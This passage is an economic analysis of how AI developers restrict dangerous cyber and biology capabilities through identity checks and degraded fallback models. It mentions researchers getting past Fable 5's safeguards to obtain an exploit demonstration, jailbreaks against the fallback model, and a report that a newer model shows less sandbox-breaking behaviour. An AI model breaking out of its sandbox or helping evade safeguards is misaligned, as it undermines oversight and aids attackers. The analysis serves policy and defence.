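Biologists waited longer for access. In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable 5 that kept the cybersecurity safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August, reports that the first participants had enrolled in a programme the company was developing with the US government. Other professional biologists could still use only its weaker Opus models for work covered by the biology and chemistry safeguards. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers could apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos 5.2.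 The document describes the users as vetted but gives no review time or number of places.

So an individual defender can now hope to get access to a Mythos model in about two days, whereas in April only about 50 organisations had it. Defense Access requires little evidence, and an impostor with a convincing identity might well pass. Anthropic relies on other measures to limit what an impostor could do, including monitoring and the remaining safeguards on offensive work.

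### When Anthropic could not check nationality

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic couldn't identify which of its users were foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

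The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. This was a simple case of pooling, in which both groups got the terms meant for one.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some already available to the public, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown denied potential attackers very little on this task, while legitimate users lost all use of the new models.

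On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic had already vetted the organisations using Mythos 5, but they lost access too. Vetting a company as a trustworthy defender doesn't establish the nationality of each employee who uses its account. The documents Anthropic now accepts wouldn't always establish it either, since a driver's licence often doesn't show citizenship. A developer can act quickly on a new rule only if it has already collected the information the rule depends on.

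Collecting that information in advance would have protected American users, but not a hospital in Canada or a foreign researcher at an American university. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to assess users' nationality. If they adopt such controls, more people will have to hand over documents for reasons unrelated to how they use the model.

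### Who is left out

An identity check can reduce the proportion of misusers among those admitted, which an ordinary ordeal often can't do. Suppose 10,000 legitimate users and 10 misusers apply, and the check passes 90 per cent of the legitimate users and 20 per cent of the misusers. The developer then admits 9,000 legitimate users and two misusers, so the number of misusers per 1,000 legitimate users falls from 1 to about 0.2.

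But the developer has turned away 1,000 legitimate users to keep out eight misusers, or 125 for each one. This is worthwhile only if a misuser's access would do more than 125 times as much harm as a legitimate user's access does good. That may well be true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it is less obvious for one that helps amateurs break into badly protected websites.

Identity checks don't exclude people at random. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 from individual access to Daybreak, so a talented 17-year-old who hunts for software flaws can't qualify. OpenAI also doesn't offer the programme in every region. Anthropic won't accept a photocopy of an identity document, which rules out people who have lost the original or never had one. These people can't pass the check, however much they value access or however hard they are willing to work for it.

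Independent researchers can get defensive access from Anthropic and OpenAI but can't apply as individuals for the tiers that cover penetration testing. A self-employed tester could set up a company, but if it is new and she has no accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, it won't meet Anthropic's requirements. Students must apply to OpenAI's biology programme through an institution, so an independent biologist can't get access. Wybitul worried that certificates available in only some countries would exclude legitimate researchers, and suggested manual approval while developers worked with regional authorities on a better solution.

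Checks can also go wrong for people who have the right documents. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts. It apologised and invited some users to apply again, without promising to restore their access. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so a legitimate user may not know what to correct.

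Developers can give some of these people part of the benefit without checking them as strictly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only a finished result, such as a fix for a flaw. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit. A small clinic could benefit from such a product even if none of its staff could pass a Red Team review. A penetration tester, who needs the exploit itself, would gain much less.

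### What happens to the documents

Even people who pass the check have to give up some privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic can store a scan of a consumer's identity document, a photograph or video of her, and a template of her facial geometry, depending on how it verifies her. Some countries treat such templates as biometric data. If a template is stolen, she can't change her face the way she could change a password.

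Wybitul warns that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. These risks may matter most to people whose work is legitimate but sensitive. A researcher who investigates a government's spyware, for example, might not want a company to hold a record of her name and her questions. The identity check burdens her more than someone who checks a shop's website for flaws, even if they fill in the same form.

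A leak of identity documents could also make the checks less effective. If criminals obtained thousands of scans, the price of another identity would probably fall, which would lower the maximum deterrence the checks could provide. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping fewer documents and deleting them sooner.

Exposure, however, depends on keeping records. Anthropic requires most users of Mythos-class models to let it keep their data for 30 days, after which it deletes the data in almost all cases. Thirty days may be enough to connect a user with a network attack that begins soon after the conversation. But a biological attack could take many months to prepare, and Anthropic might have deleted the conversation by the time investigators looked for it.

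## Does a degraded free tier with a verified way round it separate the two groups?

Developers now use degraded outputs and identity checks together. When OpenAI rerouted users' requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to a weaker model, those users could regain the stronger one by verifying their identity. Similarly, Anthropic lets anyone use Claude Fable 5.2 and offers Claude Mythos 5.2 at the same price to users who pass a check.

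Here, "free tier" means the version that needs no check, even if customers pay to use it. Let D be the share of the full model's value that a user loses by staying in the free tier. If she values the full model at v, the free tier is worth (1 − D)v to her, so she gains Dv by verifying. She will verify if Dv is more than c, the burden of going through the check.

A misuser makes the same calculation, except that he may fail. If his chance of passing is p, he expects to gain pDv, and he stays in the free tier if this is less than his cost. Using L for the legitimate user and M for the misuser, the two groups separate if

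c_L/v_L < D < c_M/(p × v_M).

Suppose a legitimate user values the full model at 100 and the check costs her 10. A misuser values it at 400, the check costs him 120, and he is sure to pass. D then has to lie between 0.1 and 0.3 to separate the two.

| Value lost in the free tier | Her gain from verifying (cost 10) | His gain from verifying (cost 120) | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 5 | 20 | Nobody |
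| 20 per cent | 20 | 80 | Only the legitimate user |
| 40 per cent | 40 | 160 | Both |

The misuser values the model four times as much as the legitimate user does, but the check costs him 12 times as much. His rate of substitution, v/c, is therefore about 3.3, compared with 10 for her. If both are sure to pass the check, a level of degradation D that separates them exists only when his rate is lower than hers. If the check cost him 10, as it does her, he would verify once the free tier lost more than 2.5 per cent of its value, while she would verify only once it lost more than 10 per cent.

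Neither the degraded free tier nor the identity check would separate these two users alone. If the developer refused all dangerous requests from unverified users, D would be 1, and the misuser would forge documents at a cost of 120 to get something worth 400 to him. If it offered only the degraded model, both users would get the same thing. Using both works because the free tier already gives the misuser most of what he wants, so he has little reason to forge documents.

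### What moves the limits

If the misuser passes only half the time, his expected gain halves and the upper limit on D doubles to 0.6. If he passes less than 30 per cent of the time, the limit is above 1, so he wouldn't apply even if the developer refused his requests altogether.

Legitimate users can fail verification too. OpenAI warns applicants to its cybersecurity programme that approval is not automatic. If the legitimate user has an 80 per cent chance of passing, she will apply only if the free tier deprives her of at least 12.5 per cent of the model's value.

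If the misuser can pay 40 for a borrowed identity that always passes the check, the upper limit on D falls to 0.1. This is also the lower limit, so no value of D separates the two groups.

A stricter check helps less if the risk of punishment is the misuser's main deterrent. Suppose 20 of his 120 is the effort of applying and 100 is the risk that the police later trace an attack to his verified account. He makes the effort whether or not he passes, but he faces the risk only if he passes. With a 50 per cent chance of passing, his expected total is 20 + 50 = 70, so the upper limit is 0.35 instead of 0.6.

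The misuser might also skip the check and try to get full answers from the free tier with a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model or its safeguards. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that outside testers competing for a bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic thinks preventing them all is probably impossible, and aims to make the rest slow and costly. If a reliable jailbreak cost the misuser 60, he would use it whenever D was above 0.15, however strict the identity check was.

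The lower limit on degradation depends on how much a user will do with the model once she is verified, because she goes through the check once but benefits for as long as her access lasts. A consultant who tests one system a year might value the full model at only 20. If verifying cost her 10, she would do it only if the free tier lost more than half of that value. The cost of verifying also varies between users. Many security professionals, for example, already own the kind of hardware key that OpenAI asks for.

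### What the misuser keeps

The two groups can separate perfectly while the misuser still does a lot of harm, because he keeps the free tier. To stop him from applying, the developer has to leave him a free model worth at least

v_M − c_M/p.

In the example, this is 280 out of 400 if he always passes and 160 if he passes half the time.

The next table uses the earlier case of 10,000 legitimate users who value full access at 100 each and one misuser who would cause harm of 5,000,000q⁴ with a model of quality q. In the free tier, q is 1 − D. The misuser passes the identity check half the time and keeps the free tier if he fails.

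| Value lost in the free tier | Legitimate users' total gain | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 950,000 | 4,073,000 | −3,123,000 |
| 20 per cent | 900,000 | 2,048,000 | −1,148,000 |
| 40 per cent | 900,000 | 648,000 | 252,000 |
| 60 per cent | 900,000 | 128,000 | 772,000 |
| 80 per cent | 900,000 | 2,504,000 | −1,604,000 |

Once the legitimate users have verified, further cuts to the free tier don't affect them, so the developer should make it as weak as it can without tempting the misuser to apply. The best free tier loses 60 per cent of its value and gives a net benefit of 772,000, compared with 276,000 for the best single cap on everyone's quality. But if the developer cuts a little more, the misuser applies and gets the full model half the time. A developer that doesn't know the exact limit should therefore stay well below it.

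If the misuser always passes the identity check, the developer can degrade the free tier by only 30 per cent. Even at that limit, the misuser does about 1.2 million of harm in the free tier, more than the legitimate users gain. The developer would then do better to drop the verified route and give everyone the capped model.

The cut also hurts legitimate users who cannot verify, such as a penetration tester whose firm is too new. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cannot verify, each loses 60 at the best D, instead of the 10 they would lose by verifying. This lowers the total by 50,000, but the cut is still worth making in this example.

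Real fallback models are still useful to misusers. Johnson, a reporter at CyberScoop, writes that the Opus model that Fable 5 falls back to could produce a full working exploit for the Firefox browser 8.8 per cent of the time and a partial one 68.8 per cent. These figures are for the model without its guardrails, so a misuser in the free tier would normally do worse. But according to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 happened on the fallback model.

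But a large cut encourages people to sell their access. At a D of 0.6, a verified account is worth 240 more than the free tier to the misuser, but only 60 more to the legitimate user. If she sold him her account for 150, both would gain, apart from the risk of being caught. So as the developer degrades the free tier further, misusers will pay more for a borrowed identity, and more account holders may be tempted to sell.

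### If the cut is aimed at misusers

So far, both groups have lost the same share of value in the free tier. A classifier can target the degradation so that misusers lose a larger share, but this makes it harder for verification to separate the groups, because misusers then have more reason to forge documents and legitimate users have less reason to apply.

Suppose a misuser always passes the identity check, and the cut to the free tier takes twice as large a share from him as from a legitimate user. She verifies if she loses more than 10 per cent, and he verifies if he loses more than 30 per cent, which happens when she loses more than 15. The cut therefore separates them only if it takes between 10 and 15 per cent from her. If it takes three times as large a share from him, he verifies whenever she does, so no cut separates them.

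This is less of a problem than it sounds, because she may not need to verify if the degradation mainly affects him. If it takes 27 per cent from him and 3 per cent from her, both stay in the free tier, and she loses 3 rather than the 10 she would lose by verifying.

Anthropic's recent changes have probably given many users less reason to verify. Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If a user's losses fell by the same 55 per cent, someone who used to lose 16 per cent of the model's value would now lose about 7 per cent. If the burden of verifying were equal to 10 per cent of that value, she would have verified before but would not now.

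But the average may hide large differences. For example, a virologist had as much reason to apply after the August changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards as before them.

### Sorting by difference and by ratio

Economists have also studied when a designer should combine ordeals and damage. Tokarski's argument against damage applies when there is one scarce good. His main results cover two goods, and whether to combine ordeals and damage then depends on how people's valuations of the two goods are related.

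Suppose a housing agency has one old flat and one new flat to give away. A student who lives with her parents values the old flat at 10 and the new one at 80. A family with nowhere to live values the old flat at 120 and the new one at 200. Both the student and the family prefer the new flat.

The agency could require people who want the new flat to queue. If queueing lowers the payoff from the new flat by 70, the student gets 10 from either flat and takes the old one, assuming ties go to the old flat. The family gets 130 from the new flat and 120 from the old one, so it queues.

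Alternatively, the agency could make people wait so long for the new flat that it loses 40 per cent of its value. The new flat is then worth 120 to the family, the same as the old one, so the family takes the old flat. The student takes the new one, which is still worth 48 to her.

| | Student | Family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue for the new flat | Old flat, 10 | New flat, 130 | 140 |
| Long wait for the new flat | New flat, 48 | Old flat, 120 | 168 |

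The queue sorts people by the difference between their two valuations, which is 80 for the family and 70 for the student. On a graph with the value of the old flat along the bottom and the value of the new flat up the side, a 45-degree line separates the people who choose each flat. The wait sorts people by the ratio of their valuations, which is 8 for the student and about 1.7 for the family, so the dividing line is a ray from the origin. Tokarski shows that no combination of fixed tolls for undamaged goods can sort people this way.

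With the queue, the family that gains most from the new flat gets it, but queuing uses up 70 of their gain of 80. With the wait, the flat goes to someone who gains slightly less but keeps more of her gain. Drawing lots, which Tokarski's model rules out, would do better than either, with an average total of 205.

In Tokarski's example, valuations range from 0 to 1, and a third of the population values good B at slightly over 0.5 more than good A. There isn't enough B for many more people, so the designer must set a toll of 0.5 on it. The toll cancels nearly all their gain from choosing B, leaving total welfare almost the same as if everyone had received A for free. If the designer damages B instead, it goes to people who care little for A, and many of them keep a substantial gain.

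### When a damaged option helps

Tokarski starts with undamaged goods and tolls that make demand for each good equal its supply. To find out when damage is worth using, he then adds a slightly damaged version of one good at a discount.

Suppose valuations run from 0 to 100, and the new version is 1 per cent worse but has a toll that is 0.8 lower. Someone who values the good at 60 loses 0.6 in quality and saves 0.8, so she gains by switching. Someone who values it at 90 would lose 0.9 to save 0.8, so he keeps the full version. But the discount also attracts people who would otherwise have chosen the other good or nothing. The designer has to raise tolls to bring demand back down, which hurts everyone who pays them.

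The damaged version is therefore most useful if it benefits many people who already choose the good and attracts few new ones. Among people who value B at b, the relevant ratio is

F(a|b)/f(a|b).

The variable a is the valuation of A at which such a person is indifferent between the two goods. F(a|b) is the share of such people who value A at less than a and so choose B. The density f(a|b) measures how many are close to switching.

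Theorem 1 gives conditions under which tolls alone, whether ordeals or fees, are best. Apart from some technical assumptions, it requires that this ratio and the matching ratio for the other good each never fall as either valuation rises, and strictly rise with at least one of them. The designer should then offer only undamaged goods, with tolls that match demand to supply. This holds whether the tolls are pure waste or money that someone can use. The conditions hold, for example, when the two valuations are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

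By Theorem 2, the best menu includes a damaged option if the gains to people who already choose the good outweigh the losses from higher tolls. If tolls are pure waste and there are enough goods for everyone, this happens when the ratio tends to be higher among people who value the good less, since they gain most from the discounted version. For some populations, neither theorem applies.

The answer depends largely on affiliation, the tendency of people who value one good highly to value the other highly too. If valuations are positively affiliated, someone who values the new flat only moderately probably cares little for the old one and is not about to switch. People who value the new flat highly tend to value the old one too, so more of them are close to switching. A discounted, damaged version then benefits people with moderate valuations without attracting much new demand.

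Tokarski illustrates this with a population in which the density of people with valuations a and b is proportional to

exp(λab).

If λ is 0, the valuations are unrelated. People who value both goods at 1 are about 20 times as common as people who value one at 1 and the other at 0 if λ is 3, and about one-twentieth as common if λ is −3. Tokarski assumes that tolls are pure waste and that there are enough goods for everyone, and shows that damage is never worth using when λ is zero or negative but is always worth using when λ is large enough.

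He expects negative affiliation for appointments at offices in different parts of a city, because people who live near one office live far from another. If so, popular offices should use booking fees or queues instead of long waitlists. Public housing is more likely to show positive affiliation, because a family in great need values almost any flat. In that case, the best design might include waitlists of different lengths.

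### General and dual-use capability as two goods

Suppose the two goods are a model for general work and a model with dual-use skills. People who use AI all day may value both highly, while people who write an occasional letter value neither much. This would be positive affiliation, and Tokarski's results might favour offering a weakened dual-use model alongside the full one. If most people who want dual-use skills have little interest in general work, the results favour offering only the full dual-use model, behind an identity check.

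The analogy fails in several ways, most seriously because Tokarski's designer does not worry that any user will cause harm. Damage is attractive in his model because it lets recipients keep more of what they gain, but a developer does not want misusers to benefit in this way.

Sorting by ratio could also select the wrong people. The next table uses invented valuations. Users must choose between the two models, and the developer either imposes an ordeal of 100 on the dual-use model or cuts its value by 30 per cent.

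| User | Value of general model | Value of dual-use model | Choice with the ordeal | Choice with the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1,000 | 1,300 | Dual-use | General |
| Extortion gang | 100 | 500 | Dual-use | Dual-use |
| Extremist | 5 | 50 | General | Dual-use |

The cut drives away the bank and keeps the extremist, because he has almost no other use for the model. The ordeal does the opposite, but neither keeps out the gang, whose valuations differ a lot by either measure.

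Damaging the good also becomes more attractive in Tokarski's model if the people least willing to bear a toll value the good but find the toll especially burdensome, like poor households deterred by fees. A discount then gives them a lot of relief. An extortion gang that avoids an identity check fits the same description, so Tokarski's designer would want to make access easier for it.

Scarcity is another difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Tokarski points out that a damaged good, such as a flat that someone has to wait for, still uses up a whole unit of supply. But a developer with enough computing power can give a weaker model to millions of people without taking the stronger one away from anybody. It doesn't need tolls to match demand to supply, so it may not need the rise in tolls that limits the use of damage in Tokarski's model.

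Finally, each person in the model receives only one good, whereas Mythos can do everything that Fable can. OpenAI lets approved users of its coding app turn on reduced refusals for individual requests, so they don't have to choose one version for all their work.

### Hiring with two tracks

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* comes closer to what developers do in one respect, because the employer it describes already knows something about each applicant. Qian and Yu propose a "dual-track rule", under which the employer hires applicants with excellent credentials directly, without asking for a cover letter or a test assignment. Some applicants with weaker credentials can still be hired if they submit an impressive enough piece of work. The employer slightly raises the credentials required for direct hiring to make room for them.

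The second track has to separate good applicants from those who are only good at using AI to polish their work. Qian and Yu do this by setting a standard so high that even the most skilled polisher would not find it worthwhile to meet unless she also had real ability. This excludes most good applicants too, but those who get in are better, on average, than the people they replace.

Qian and Yu proved that when polishing skill varies widely, the dual-track rule captures nearly all of the gain from looking at submitted work, so a much more complicated rule could do little better. But that gain may be tiny. In one of their examples, hiring on credentials alone produces a value of 1.375, and the second track adds about 0.01 divided by the spread of polishing skill. If the spread is 10, the increase is less than 0.1 per cent.

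OpenAI let large companies request access for a whole team through their usual contact at OpenAI, while individuals had to verify their identity. Similarly, Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself, while other organisations have to send evidence to its Cyber Verification Program. A developer that already knows a hospital well gains little by making each of the hospital's security staff photograph a passport, so it can reserve such checks for applicants it doesn't know.

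Qian and Yu's rule depends on polishing skill having an upper limit. If some applicants with given credentials can produce almost anything with almost no effort, no standard is high enough, and the rule doesn't offer that group the second track. A demand for better credentials would fail in the same way if identities were cheap to borrow.

In Qian and Yu's model, polishing skill is unrelated to ability, but skill at deceiving an identity check is probably more common among misusers, since some of them steal credentials for a living. Passing the check could therefore be weaker evidence of good intentions than if everyone were equally good at cheating. The stakes also differ, because the employer's worst mistake is giving a job to an unsuitable person, which does much less damage than giving a misuser the full AI model might.

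### When the full model pulls ahead

A free tier that separates the two groups today may stop doing so when the developer releases a better model. Suppose the full model is worth 400 to the misuser and the fallback 300, so D is 0.25. He would gain 100 by verifying, less than his cost of 120, so he stays in the free tier. If the developer then improves the full model but keeps the old fallback, the misuser will verify once the full model is worth more than 420 to him.

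| | Full model's value to him | Fallback's value to him | D | Upper limit on D if he always passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 400 | 300 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| After the release | 500 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| After an upgrade to the fallback | 500 | 380 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The release both raises D and lowers the limit. The misuser would now gain 200 by verifying, so he applies. To stop him, the developer can improve the fallback until it is worth at least 380 to him. Unless the check gets stricter, deterring him requires keeping the fallback's value to him within 120 of the full model's, so any further increase in the full model's value to him has to be matched by an equal increase in the value of what he gets for free.

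The developer could instead improve the check. If the misuser passed only half the time, the limit after the release would be 0.48, and the old fallback would still be weak enough to protect against him without giving him a reason to apply. But the stricter check has to be ready by the time the new model comes out, because he has a reason to apply from the first day.

Since June, Fable has gone from version 5 to 5.2. Anthropic has upgraded its fallback for biology along with Fable, but has not changed its fallback for offensive hacking. If Fable has become better at hacking since then, a verified account has become more valuable to attackers.

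The full model has become more valuable to legitimate users too. Suppose another security professional values the full model at 100 and puts the burden of the check at 30, which is unusually high. With a D of 0.25, the free tier is worth 75 to her, so she would gain only 25 by verifying and doesn't apply. If the new model is worth 125 to her and the fallback is still worth 75, she gains 50 by verifying, so she applies. A wider gap therefore brings in more applications from both groups. Anthropic's reviews for its Red Team tier already take longer than its two-week target, and a developer that hurries through a backlog may let more impostors pass.

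Open-weight models can reduce the misuser's incentive to apply. If he can download one worth 380 to him, he compares the full model with that instead of with the fallback, and he gains only 120 by verifying. The developer could then keep the old fallback, or weaken it further, without giving him more reason to forge documents. But the misuser would have a model worth 380 whatever the developer did.
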